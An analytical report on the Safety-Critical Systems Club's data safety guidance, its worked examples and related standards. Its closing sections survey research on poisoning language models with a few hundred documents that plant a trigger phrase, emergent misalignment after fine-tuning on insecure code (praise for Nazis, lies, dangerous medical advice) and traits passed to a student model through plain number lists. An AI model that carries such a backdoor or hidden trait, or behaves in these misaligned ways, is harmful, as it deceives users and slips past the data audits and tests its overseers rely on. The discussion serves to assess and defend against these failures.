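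The tables cover only five of the 25 data categories, and the club encourages organisations to add others. Some ratings are also puzzling. The club highly recommends sampling and diverse sources at DSAL1 and DSAL2 but only recommends them at DSAL3 and DSAL4. This makes sense for sampling if teams check every item at the higher levels, but it is hard to see why a second source should matter less as the danger grows. The club plans to explain the treatments whose benefit is not obvious.

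### Twelve requirements for test data

The health-record manufacturer rated the test data for its finished system as DSAL1 and decided that 14 properties mattered. The tables listed 30 techniques for this data, four of them highly recommended: a data flow diagram, a data model, a data dictionary and a manual review. The manufacturer turned 26 of the 30 into data safety requirements, which require specific actions to achieve, keep or demonstrate a data property.

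| | Requirement | Techniques behind it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Keep the test data under configuration management, and define who may create or change it | Governance model, authorisation |
| R2 | Back up the data, move copies off site and test that the backups can be restored | Five techniques for electronic storage |
| R3 | Model the data as patient "journeys" that exercise every function | Data flow diagram, data model, data dictionary |
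| R4 | Imitate data from other systems using manual entry and spreadsheets | Informal and manual production of test data |
| R5 | Reuse codes, names and addresses from an earlier system, which the clinical safety officer has reviewed | Test data from real data, data reuse |
| R6 | Put deliberate errors in some of the data | Error seeding |
| R7 | Review the data against set criteria, and check it with validated scripts | Credibility and syntax checks, manual review, ground-truth check, defined trust levels |
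| R8 | Carry out an internal quality audit | Auditing |
| R9 | Spot-check imported data against its source | Feedback testing |
| R10 | Use a quality management system that complies with ISO 9001 | All |
| R11 | Log data processing | Logging |
| R12 | Ask each client to confirm that the data suits its circumstances | Client sign-off, test data from the client |

The manufacturer rejected the other four techniques. One used data from the system's first runs, but the manufacturer needed the test data before then, so it planned to reconsider this technique later. The other three were for paper records, which the system does not have. These were easy decisions, and the example would be more useful if the manufacturer had also had to justify rejecting a relevant but expensive technique.

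The requirements might not catch a dangerous fault, such as the import program's rounding of potassium results. If the test data contains only whole numbers, the patient journeys will not reveal the rounding, and the scripts will not flag a level of 4 or 7. R12 offers the best chance of finding the fault, if a client notices that real results have decimals.

A technique can also appear in the list without being required. The manufacturer counts a ground-truth check, which compares data with real-world measurements, under R7, but R7 as worded requires only a review against criteria and some scripts.

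The example also departs from the club's matching rule twice. Logging is not listed for test data, so it should not be among the 30 techniques, although R11 depends on it. Authentication, which confirms where data came from, should be among them because it suits test data and supports explainability, one of the 14 properties. Both slips are minor, but they are likely to lead readers to make similar mistakes.

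Choosing the wrong properties has a larger effect. The club highly recommends configuration management at every level, but the tables link it only to traceability and history, neither of which was among the 14 properties the manufacturer chose. The manufacturer sensibly included configuration management in R1 anyway.

### The plan and the RADISH tool

A data safety management plan records these decisions. The club suggests that the plan cover the system's boundaries, the owners of the data, the assumptions, the effects of the DSALs on development and testing, any conflicts with security, and the project's own version of the tables. A project can put all this in its ordinary safety plan, as the manufacturer did.

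RADISH, the Risk Assessor for Data Integrity and Safety Hazards, automates the search through the tables. In *Data Safety Analysis using RADISH*, Atkins and Atkins (2023) say that their company, Mission Critical Applications, built the tool because it found the table-driven process "difficult (and error-prone) to apply". An engineer enters the artefacts and the properties each one needs, and RADISH lists the recommended techniques. The engineer accepts or rejects each technique and records the reasons. RADISH can then produce a report for the safety case.

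Such a tool should prevent mistakes like the two in the example, but it cannot detect a property missing from the list. The Lloyd's Register Foundation paid for a proof of concept, and Innovate UK, a government funding agency, then funded further work. In February 2025 the tool was usable but not ready for production, and its developers were looking for projects to try it on. A year later, the Safety-Critical Systems Club still called it a prototype in version 4.0 of its guidance.

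### Six principles and fifty objectives

Hawkins and colleagues called their software safety principles "4 + 1" because four concern requirements and hazards, and the fifth concerns how much confidence the evidence for those four should give. The club applied all five to data and added a sixth in version 4.0. The principles now head a list of 50 objectives, up from 14 in version 3.7.

| Principle | Objectives | Example of the evidence |
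|---|---|---|
| 1. Define data safety requirements that address the data's contribution to hazards | 14 | A list of risks linked to artefacts and properties |
| 2. Keep the intent of those requirements as the design becomes more detailed | 9 | Records tracing DSALs through the design |
| 3. Satisfy the requirements | 9 | Verification reports |
| 4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that comes from the system's use of data | 6 | A report on unintended behaviour |
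| 5. Match the confidence in the evidence to the data's contribution to risk | 5 | Remaining risks recorded in the safety case |
| 6. Maintain all the principles through change and reuse | 7 | A data safety management plan that stays in force |

One objective under the second principle is to carry DSALs through every level of the design. If the health organisation rates potassium results as DSAL4, its records should show that rating for the import program, the database and the doctor's screen. If the database specification mentioned only "test results, DSAL2", the DSAL4 rating would have been lost.

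Under the third principle, an organisation must use trusted tools to produce its verification evidence. The manufacturer's checking scripts produce such evidence, and it could test them on the data with deliberate errors. A script that finds only 17 of 20 errors needs work, but even finding all 20 would show only that it can detect the kinds of error somebody thought to insert.

The sixth principle covers data and systems that people put to new uses. Drawing on press reports, the Safety-Critical Systems Club describes What3Words, an app that identifies any place on Earth by three words. Its designers meant it to help friends meet, but emergency services began to use it to find people in danger, although nobody had redesigned it for rescues. The app was working as designed, but some addresses sound almost the same when callers read them aloud, such as likely.stage.sock and likely.stages.sock,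 which are on opposite sides of the River Clyde. In 2021 Mountain Rescue England and Wales said that it had been sent to 45 wrong locations in a year.

An organisation that conforms to version 4.0 must monitor how people use its system and analyse how changes in use affect safety. The evidence listed is vague, because for all seven objectives under this principle the club says only that the management plan continues to apply throughout the system's life. An assessor should ask to see the analysis.

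### Claiming conformance

In Volume 1 of version 4.0, "shall" means that an organisation must provide evidence of meeting an objective before it claims conformance. "Should" means that there may be good reasons not to meet it, but the organisation must understand the implications, document them and get approval. "May" marks an option that needs no justification. Of the 50 objectives, 47 use "shall" and three use "should". The words have their ordinary meanings in the other two volumes.

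The Safety-Critical Systems Club intends conformance with version 4.0 to imply conformance with earlier editions. Conformance with an earlier edition does not imply conformance with version 4.0, which has compulsory objectives that version 3.7 lacks, such as analysing what malicious data could do and monitoring the system throughout its life.

The implication fails in at least one case. Version 4.0 no longer requires a review of past accidents, so an organisation that omits the review for approved reasons can conform to version 4.0 but not to version 3.7. An organisation whose contract names version 3.7 should therefore do the review.

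One compulsory objective is to satisfy the DSALs, and the evidence for this is conformance "by reference to the mitigation tables". But the tables are in Volume 2, which is informative, so a team can presumably use other techniques if it explains how they satisfy the DSAL.

### Who uses the guidance

Many organisations have helped to write the guidance. The working group had 88 members in early 2023. The Safety-Critical Systems Club lists past meetings at the air traffic control company NATS, Rolls-Royce, Thales, the missile maker MBDA and Highways England. Hosting a meeting suggests interest but does not show that the host uses the guidance on its own projects.

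There is much less evidence that the guidance is used. Atkins and Atkins write that industry increasingly uses it, and that DCB0129, DCB0160 and the forthcoming edition of IEC 61508 refer to it. They belong to the working group and are developing a tool for readers of the guidance, so they are not neutral. A standard may also cite the guidance only as further reading.

Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2024), a British engineering firm, offers data safety assessments to public-sector buyers and says it applies "novel data safety guidance and techniques", but it does not name the club's guidance. Published accounts of a real project that followed the whole process are hard to find.

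### Whether it works

There seems to be no evidence that following the guidance reduces accidents or reveals hazards that other methods miss. Neither the accident catalogue nor the 2020 hazard study compares projects that used the guidance with projects that did not.

Serious accidents are rare, which makes it hard to test whether the guidance prevents them. Suppose data contributes to one serious accident per 1,000 systems a year, and the guidance halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 system-years in each group, or 4,700 systems for ten years. Voluntary guidance is unlikely to get a trial that large, and it would be unreasonable to ignore obvious hazards while waiting for one.

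The case for the guidance is also stronger for its individual techniques than for the whole process. Checksums, backups and record counts work as engineers expect. The Covid-19 results that Public Health England lost in a spreadsheet are a useful test. Missing results could have contributed to several deaths, so the default matrix gives at least DSAL3. At that level, the club highly recommends comparing the size of the data before and after a transfer, which would have exposed the loss. But it also highly recommends about 30 other techniques for completeness in dynamic data, without ranking them by usefulness. The agency would also first have had to recognise the spreadsheet as a safety risk.

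The argument against applying the guidance is that it takes work with no certain benefit. The manufacturer had to search 107 techniques and write 12 requirements for data at the lowest level above zero. That time could have gone to testing the system or talking to nurses. Documents can also give false confidence, as the outdated French review did on the Cambrian lines.

On balance, the guidance is a reasonable source of checks for a team without its own data standard, but a regulator would need better evidence before making all 50 objectives compulsory.

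Errors would be easier to study than accidents. If a hospital receives 100,000 test results a year and files one in 1,000 under the wrong patient, it makes about 100 errors a year. A fall to 50 after it adopted the guidance would be too large to be explained by chance. Something else, such as new laboratory software, might have caused the improvement, so the hospital should compare its figures with those of similar hospitals that had not adopted the guidance.

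## Applying the guidance to training data

Errors are harder to define in training data than in hospital records. A hospital that files test results under the wrong patients can find the errors by checking the laboratory's records. A training image can be sharp and correctly labelled, but the training set may still contain too few images like it. The working group's advice on machine learning is mostly general, and its detailed tables of techniques do not cover training data.

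### The guidance on machine learning

In version 3.7 of its guidance, the Safety-Critical Systems Club puts training data in the configuration group, with data such as network addresses and site settings. The typical example is a set of images for pattern recognition. The club notes that the data may be real or synthetic and may have to include or exclude unusual cases.

Classifying training data as configuration data is debatable. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, argue that training data encodes the requirements that developers want a model to embody, so any safety argument has to consider the data explicitly. An infusion pump's settings adjust a program whose functions are specified elsewhere. Nobody writes a specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and the training images take its place. On this view, training data has at least as much in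 common with requirements, which the club puts in its context group. The choice could affect when engineers check the data, because they review requirements early but often check settings only at installation, when a gap in the images would be expensive to fill.

Appendix J of version 3.7 gives five pages of advice on AI and machine learning. A self-driving car can meet an effectively infinite number of situations, but any dataset is finite, so the club considers it crucial to have a process for extending the system when it meets a new situation. The appendix refers readers to ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation.

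Rare dangerous events are the hardest to cover in training data. Engineers try to make them rare, so cameras seldom record them, and staging them may be too dangerous or too expensive. If they are also scarce in the test data, a model can score well overall even if it handles them badly. The club suggests simulation, artificial test sets and deliberate faults. It warns that simulated data may be unrealistic, and that adding many artificial rare events could make the model worse in ordinary "sunny day" conditions.

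Fog, heat and poor light affect sensors, which also deteriorate with age, so the club wants training data to include realistic variations based on how the sensors are likely to fail. Combining data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) creates composite data, whose properties may be hard to predict from those of the separate sensors.

Coverage is how well the data spans the conditions in which the system will work. The club has no settled measure of it. It mentions counting known hazardous situations, or the parts of a neural network that the data exercises, but insists only that the training data cover every required safety test scenario. It gives firmer advice on diversity: training and validation data should have no items in common, and items count as common if they come from the same source, simulator or mathematical model.

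The club also wants formal change control for datasets and an assessment of their quality in the safety argument. It acknowledges that the amount of data needed is hard to quantify, and that engineers have no generally agreed way to decide when a dataset's risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test. It is also wary of statistical arguments, such as those based on millions of miles of representative driving, because industries such as aviation have generally found them too weak for safety-critical systems.

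The separate appendix on AI and autonomy includes a more concrete case. Slight flaws in the coating of some car number plates, which people easily ignore, made the plates unreadable to car park cameras. The developers could hardly have anticipated every imperfect state of a plate. The club recommends that a committee vet training data, since one member may spot a gap that the others have missed. This advice is easy to follow and probably good, although a committee can only discuss gaps that somebody thinks of.

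### Language models and version 4.0

The guidance applies less well to language models. In version 3.6, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2024) judged that most of the hazards people had identified in these models arose at the level of society, the whole system or the algorithm, and so fell outside the guidance's scope. It accepted that biased, misinterpreted and arguably falsified data might still be a problem, and reviewed its advice on these problems.

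In that edition's new section on hallucinations, the club identifies bias in training data as a significant cause and recommends diverse, balanced and well-structured data and human assessment of the model's behaviour. More than half of the section in version 3.7 consists of replies from two AI systems that the group asked about the risks. The replies are generic lists of concerns such as misinformation and privacy, and an engineer will learn little from them.

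The scope limit is reasonable in principle but hard to apply. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. Its training text may have contained the wrong figure, which is a data problem, or it may have contained the right figure and the model failed to reproduce it. A team cannot tell whether the hazard is in scope until it has investigated the cause.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 2)* (2026) contains version 4.0's chapters on AI and machine learning. In its abstract, the club warns that even specially curated training data can suffer from bias, omission and poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples. Volume 1's compulsory analysis of malicious data would cover poisoning. The club still lists machine learning, language models and generative AI as subjects for further work, so a company starting a long project should expect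 the advice to change.

### An example: a pedestrian detector

This example is invented, but it follows the process and tables of version 3.7. A carmaker is developing an emergency braking system. A camera behind the windscreen feeds a neural network, which draws a box around each pedestrian, and the car brakes if someone is in its path. The company has a million training images and 50,000 test images.

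The team lists six artefacts: the training images, the boxes that labellers drew on them, the labelling instructions, the records of where and when each image was taken, the test images, and a description of the roads and weather in which the system should work. In the club's scheme, the training images and boxes are machine learning data, the test images are verification data, and the description of roads and weather is scope data. Separating the images from the boxes is useful because a perfect image can have a wrong box.

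The team then applies the data guidewords to four properties.

| Property | Guideword | Fault | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Insufficient | Only 80 training images show a wheelchair user at night | The car fails to brake for a wheelchair user |
| Fidelity | Incorrect | Half the images come from a survey van whose camera is a metre higher than the car's | The network is worse at recognising people from the car's height |
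| Integrity | Incorrect | Labellers left out people partly hidden by parked cars | The network learns to ignore people stepping out between cars |
| Traceability | Loss | A supplier provided 200,000 images without records of their origin or labellers | The team learns that one labelling firm made mistakes but cannot find all its images |

A training set of a million images could plausibly include only 80 of wheelchair users at night, if 4% of the images show night scenes and one in 500 of those includes a wheelchair user. If a tenth of those 80 were taken in rain, only eight show a wheelchair user on a rainy night. A test set of 50,000 images with the same proportions has four images of wheelchair users at night, and failing on all four lowers a network's overall score by less than 0.01 percentage points.

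A million images can also contain less variety than expected. If the company took ten frames a second from video, the set covers only about 28 hours of driving, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Dividing the frames at random would put the same pedestrian in both the training and test sets and make the test too easy. The team should divide them by journey or, better, by town, which requires the records of origin.

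### The level for the example

A missed pedestrian could die, so the severity is major. The team rates dependency as high, because the network learns what pedestrians look like only from the training data. It rates the other four rows as medium. For example, a radar and an attentive driver would catch some of the network's mistakes. The likelihood is the lowest of these ratings, so it is medium and the level is DSAL3.

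Changing only the detection rating to low would give DSAL2. A more optimistic team might justify that rating by counting the driver, the radar, the testers and the labelling firm's own reviewers as many checks. This argument is weak because reviewers who follow the same instructions as the labellers will repeat their omissions, and drivers may pay less attention once they trust the system.

The severity is also debatable. The company will install the same network in every car, so one gap in the images could lead to several deaths across a fleet of 200,000. If the team counts those deaths together, the severity is catastrophic and the level is DSAL4. The club's severity table does not specify whether to count a single accident or all accidents with the same cause. For a mass-produced car, counting them together seems more realistic.

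### Treatments for a million images

The detailed tables in version 3.7 of the guidance give 15 techniques for the 50,000 test images but none for the million training images. The team could most naturally borrow the 13 techniques in the data verification table, since they suit every category the tables do cover. Ten of them protect at least one of the four properties in the example.

| Technique | DSAL2 | DSAL3 | Practicability for a million images |
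|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | About five person-years at 30 seconds an image |
| Statistical sampling | Recommended | Highly recommended | Easy |
| Ground-truth check | Recommended | Highly recommended | Only for scenes that the company staged or measured |
| Auditing | Recommended | Highly recommended | Easy, as an audit of the labelling process |
| Tracing to source | Recommended | Highly recommended | Automatic if the company recorded origins from the start, and very hard afterwards |
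| Authentication of origin | Recommended | Highly recommended | Automatic for new images, and very hard for old ones without records |
| Defined trust levels | Recommended | Highly recommended | Easy for each supplier, but not for each image |
| Trend analysis | No general advice | Recommended | Partly automatic, for example by comparing the number of pedestrians with what the team expects for the place and hour |
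| Independent check | No general advice | Recommended | A second labeller for a sample, or a second network for every image |
| Comparison with the previous version | Recommended | Recommended | Automatic |

Moving from DSAL3 to DSAL2 cuts the number of highly recommended techniques from seven to one, so the amount of work depends heavily on how the team answers the question about detection.

Most of the techniques are practicable. A large carmaker could even do a full manual review, though it would be a poor use of five person-years if the reviewers followed the same faulty instructions as the labellers. Statistical sampling takes much less work. If the team checks 2,000 random images and finds wrong boxes on 40, the error rate is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. However, the sample has only a 15% chance of including any of the 80 images of wheelchair users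 at night. The team should look at all 80, which would take 40 minutes.

None of these techniques supplies the missing images, so the team has to write its own data safety requirement, such as at least 2,000 images of wheelchair users at night from at least 100 places. At the rate such images have turned up so far, the team would have to collect 24 million more images to get the other 1,920. Staging scenes with volunteers on a closed road, or simulating them, would be cheaper but would raise a new question about the images' fidelity to real scenes. The team could partly check this by testing the network on real night images kept out of the training set.

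The guidance also gives no method for choosing the figure of 2,000. One approach is to train the network with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 such images and see whether its detection rate is still improving at 2,000. If it is, the requirement is too low.

### Standards and methods for datasets

In Appendix J, the Safety-Critical Systems Club refers readers to AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems that the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS consists of a process and a set of patterns for the part of a safety case that deals with the machine-learning component. Developers use the system's safety requirements to derive requirements for the model, and then derive requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

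This order of work can expose hazards that are hard to see in the images. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 21 metres. Suppose the team therefore requires the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres. With a typical camera, a child 1.1 metres tall might appear about 37 pixels high at that distance. If the labelling instructions exclude anyone less than 50 pixels high, the network will have no labelled examples of such children beyond 22 metres, barely more than the stopping distance. A team using the club's method of working down from functions could find the same problem, but AMLAS makes the derivation a required step.

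The University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* sets a similar objective, that the data be "sufficiently representative" of the system's operating environment and scenarios. Developers must also show that the model has not fitted its training data so closely that it fails to generalise.

For the carmaker, the most relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 to cover AI in road vehicles. It defines a lifecycle for datasets, from requirements through verification to maintenance, and ties the dataset requirements to the safety requirements of the AI system. It covers properties including accuracy, completeness, representativeness, traceability and independence between datasets. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard and reviews it after three years, so ISO/PAS 8800 is still provisional in late 2026.

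The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. CMAC, a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, lists it as a 2024–2025 bundle on its resource page *Concept & Risk Analysis*. The series builds on ISO/IEC 25012, the general data quality standard, and adds characteristics such as balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. It doesn't link these to safety requirements, so the user has to. The carmaker's dataset could score well on balance between day and night and still contain no wheelchair users.

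In aviation, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International has worked since 2019 on a process standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. Developers would derive data requirements from the requirements for the machine-learning component and from its operating conditions. Important properties of the data include completeness and representativeness with respect to those conditions. The text was still a draft in 2025, so a supplier should check its status before citing it in a contract.

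Another of the Club's working groups has produced a document on autonomous systems. In version 3, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022) set objectives at three levels, from a single computation up to a complete platform such as a car. One objective is that the system should tolerate operational inputs inconsistent with its training inputs. This is a useful addition to the data guidance because, if the carmaker cannot collect enough images of some rare situation, the car could at least recognise that a scene is unfamiliar and slow down. The group cautioned that its objectives had a stronger basis in theory than in practice.

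The Club's two groups use different terms. In the autonomous systems document, developers use training data and test data, and independent assessors use "verification data", which may overlap with the developers' data. In Appendix J, the independent set is called "validation data", and it should share nothing with the training data. Many machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the set they use to tune a model. The carmaker should define "validation data" in its safety plan, or a supplier may hand over images that it has already used for tuning.

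The latest edition of the objectives is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), although the club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* page still presents version 3.

Version 3.7 of the data guidance cites AMLAS, ISO 21448 and the Club's objectives for autonomous systems. It is less clear whether the dataset documents cite the guidance, and none is known to require it. The lists of properties also differ, as version 4.0 of the guidance includes neither representativeness nor balance. Completeness and fidelity partly overlap with these, but a team could find nothing missing from any image or record and still not notice that 96% of the images show daylight.

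The guidance includes some properties that dataset specialists may overlook. Suppression is one example, since a withdrawn batch of wrongly labelled images must stay out of the next round of training. The carmaker would do best to take its main dataset requirements from ISO/PAS 8800 and use the club's list to check for anything they leave out.

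## Where training data differs from other data

Keeping a withdrawn batch of images out of the next round of training only helps if someone can tell which images are wrong. The guidance assumes that people can identify wrong items in any data, trace them to hazards, and judge a whole dataset by checking its properties. These assumptions hold well for navigation databases and drug libraries, but recent experiments with language models give reasons to doubt each of them for training data.

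### A runway coordinate and a label

An aircraft's navigation computer looks up a runway's position and steers towards it. If the stored position is 25 metres too far left, the aircraft will be off by the same distance, much as happened at Kathmandu in 2015. A surveyor can find the mistake by measuring the runway, an engineer can predict its effect, and the supplier can remove the hazard by correcting one entry.

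In the earlier example of a pedestrian detector, the carmaker's training program takes a small batch of images and compares the boxes the network draws with the labellers' boxes. It then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the difference. With a million images in batches of 32, the program makes 31,250 adjustments in each pass through the set, and a single missing box directly affects one of them. The car's computer holds only the weights, so the car never looks up the training images.

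One wrong label will probably not make the car miss a pedestrian, and if it does, nobody can work out from the label which one. Training the network twice, with and without the mistake, would probably not reveal the label's effect, because training usually involves some randomness and even two networks trained on identical data differ a little. Correcting the label does nothing for cars on the road until the company retrains the network and installs the new version.

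A consistent mistake, such as labellers leaving out people partly hidden by parked cars, is more serious than an error in a single item, and an engineer can identify the hazard it creates. A team assessing training data should therefore look mainly for patterns of error.

### Items, sets and training methods

Many of the club's 24 properties describe single items, so an engineer can check the format or traceability of one image without looking at the others. Completeness, continuity, sequencing and the Goldilocks property describe a set, and people can often check them by counting or by comparing the set with a list. A training set most needs to cover the situations the system will meet, but nobody has a full list of those.

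Whether training data is sufficient also depends on the model. The University of York judges sufficiency partly by how well the trained model generalises, so the same million images might be enough for one network and too few for another.

What counts as a fault can also differ, since the Safety-Critical Systems Club advises developers to deliberately put some errors into training data. A blurred photograph would be a defect in a survey archive, but it may help a pedestrian detector cope with a dirty lens if its label is correct.

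### A few malicious documents

Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from public websites that strangers can edit. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much of this text an attacker would need to control in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger models more text. They hid 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents among the ordinary ones to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

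The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but the attack still worked on them. In fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training that adapts an existing model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack's success.

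The experiment tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and more complicated behaviours may need more documents. The researchers did not test whether the behaviour would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a similar attack, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Even so, the result makes percentages a poor guide to the quality of training data. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 260 million documents if a document averages 1,000 tokens. If a supplier guaranteed that 99.99% of those documents were sound, 26,000 could still be bad, over 100 times as many as the attack needed. Scattered mistakes would probably do much less harm than 250 documents that all teach the same thing.

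Integrity is the closest match among the club's properties, but a malicious page can enter the training set exactly as its author wrote it, so a checksum would not detect it. Sampling would also be a weak defence, because reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million random documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250, which would take about 16 person-years at 30 seconds each. An automatic filter for meaningless text might have caught these documents, but probably not malicious ones in ordinary prose.

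Records of where each document came from might not help anyone notice the attack beforehand, since the source could be a respectable site that anyone can edit. They would be more useful after someone discovered the attack, because the developer could remove everything from the same source and train again. Tests of the finished model could easily miss the problem, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears.

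### Narrow examples with broad effects

The malicious documents had an effect that resembled their content, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found a case where the effect went far beyond the content. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness and no warning about it. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intend a model to do.

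A competent programmer could have found many of the faulty items by inspection. If the set was supposed to contain good code, each example had lost integrity. Identifying the hazard would have been harder. A team doing a HAZOP would probably write that the model might produce insecure programs, but would be very unlikely to add a row for medical advice.

The same researchers also fine-tuned models on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and these models did not become misaligned in the original tests. The answers were insecure in both sets, so the effect depended on the requests as well as the code. A reviewer who checked only the answers would have rated both sets equally bad.

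Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious nonsense. They then mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. One internal signal associated with misalignment rose when only 5% was bad, a level at which the tests detected no misalignment.

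*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) puts the threshold lower, reporting a dramatic drop in both safety and technical performance when 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data can hide the problem, which makes it risky to treat such figures as a tolerance. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers in standard tests less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they asked it to format its answers like the training code, the rate was 22% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

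In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were normal recipes. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who did not know about the fish recipes would have had no reason to mention fishing. This is a good reason to keep records of what went into a model, so that testers can use them to choose which situations to try.

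Fine-tuning is also a less certain way to repair a misaligned model than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues cut a model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could still misbehave on prompts resembling code.

Some harmless data seems to have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on examples of aesthetic preferences. Of their 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. For scatological preferences, the figure was 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). An earlier study had found 4.0% after fine-tuning on deliberately bad code. The preference data contained no malicious content, and it is hard to say which of the club's properties any example had lost, so an inspector would have had no reason to reject it. However, another language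 model judged the answers, and it may have misclassified odd tastes as bad intentions.

### How general the effect is

Several studies from 2026 suggest that emergent misalignment is less general than it first appeared. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 48 questions chosen in advance gave 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs, and both of those had more than 200 billion weights.

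They also found that misalignment appeared late in training, usually after the model had learned most of its task. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and preserved at least 90% of the intended skill. In the other two cases it preserved 75% and 87%.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that 40 good examples were enough to bring a misaligned model back to normal. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

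The format of the training examples matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They could also partly predict the effect before fine-tuning, because test questions closer to the training examples in the original model's internal representation tended to get more harmful answers afterwards. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

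That correlation probably overstates how well the method works for a single question, since the researchers averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. It is still encouraging for teams that use the guidance, because the method could help them decide where to look for hazards. Newer models may also be less vulnerable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds the two most recent least susceptible, although the trend is not consistent.

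Developers can therefore reduce the risk by stopping training earlier, choosing a different model or changing the format of the examples. None of these remedies restores a lost data property. The club's "format" property covers only readability, and its list of properties does not include answer length.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can acquire its teacher's traits from output that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining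 lists. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before fine-tuning and in 50% afterwards.

A reviewer could read all 10,000 lists without finding a fault, because the lists have the right format, nothing is missing, and no particular number in a made-up list is wrong. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that standard data audits would not catch the hidden signal. When the training data is ordinary text, rewording it may not help either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can survive a faithful paraphrase.

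Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less computation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

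These limits may not reassure a company that buys fine-tuning as a service. Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI, which does not give details of its procedure. So the company cannot tell whether the conditions that weakened the effect for Nief and colleagues apply to its own model.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three methods of estimating how much each piece of training data contributes to a behaviour, using three models and three animal preferences in each. For a preference for dogs in one model, the 10% of tokens that the best method scored highest produced the same effect as the whole dataset. The method worked much less well for elephants in the same model. Ranking whole lists instead of single tokens was less effective, and hardly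 worked on the largest model.

The strongest technique overall compared the teacher's output with that of teachers with different preferences. Developers cannot do this if they do not know what trait to look for or do not have access to such teachers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* suggests instead examining the direction in which the data would push a model's weights. In its experiments, that direction was related to the trait the researchers had given the teacher, so it might reveal a problem that nobody can see in the text.

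For now, records of origin offer a simpler defence. If they show that the lists came from a teacher model instructed to love wolves, a reviewer can reject the lists without reading the numbers. The records would need to include the teacher's instructions and any fine-tuning, since its name alone would not reveal the preference. They would not catch a trait that nobody knows the teacher has.

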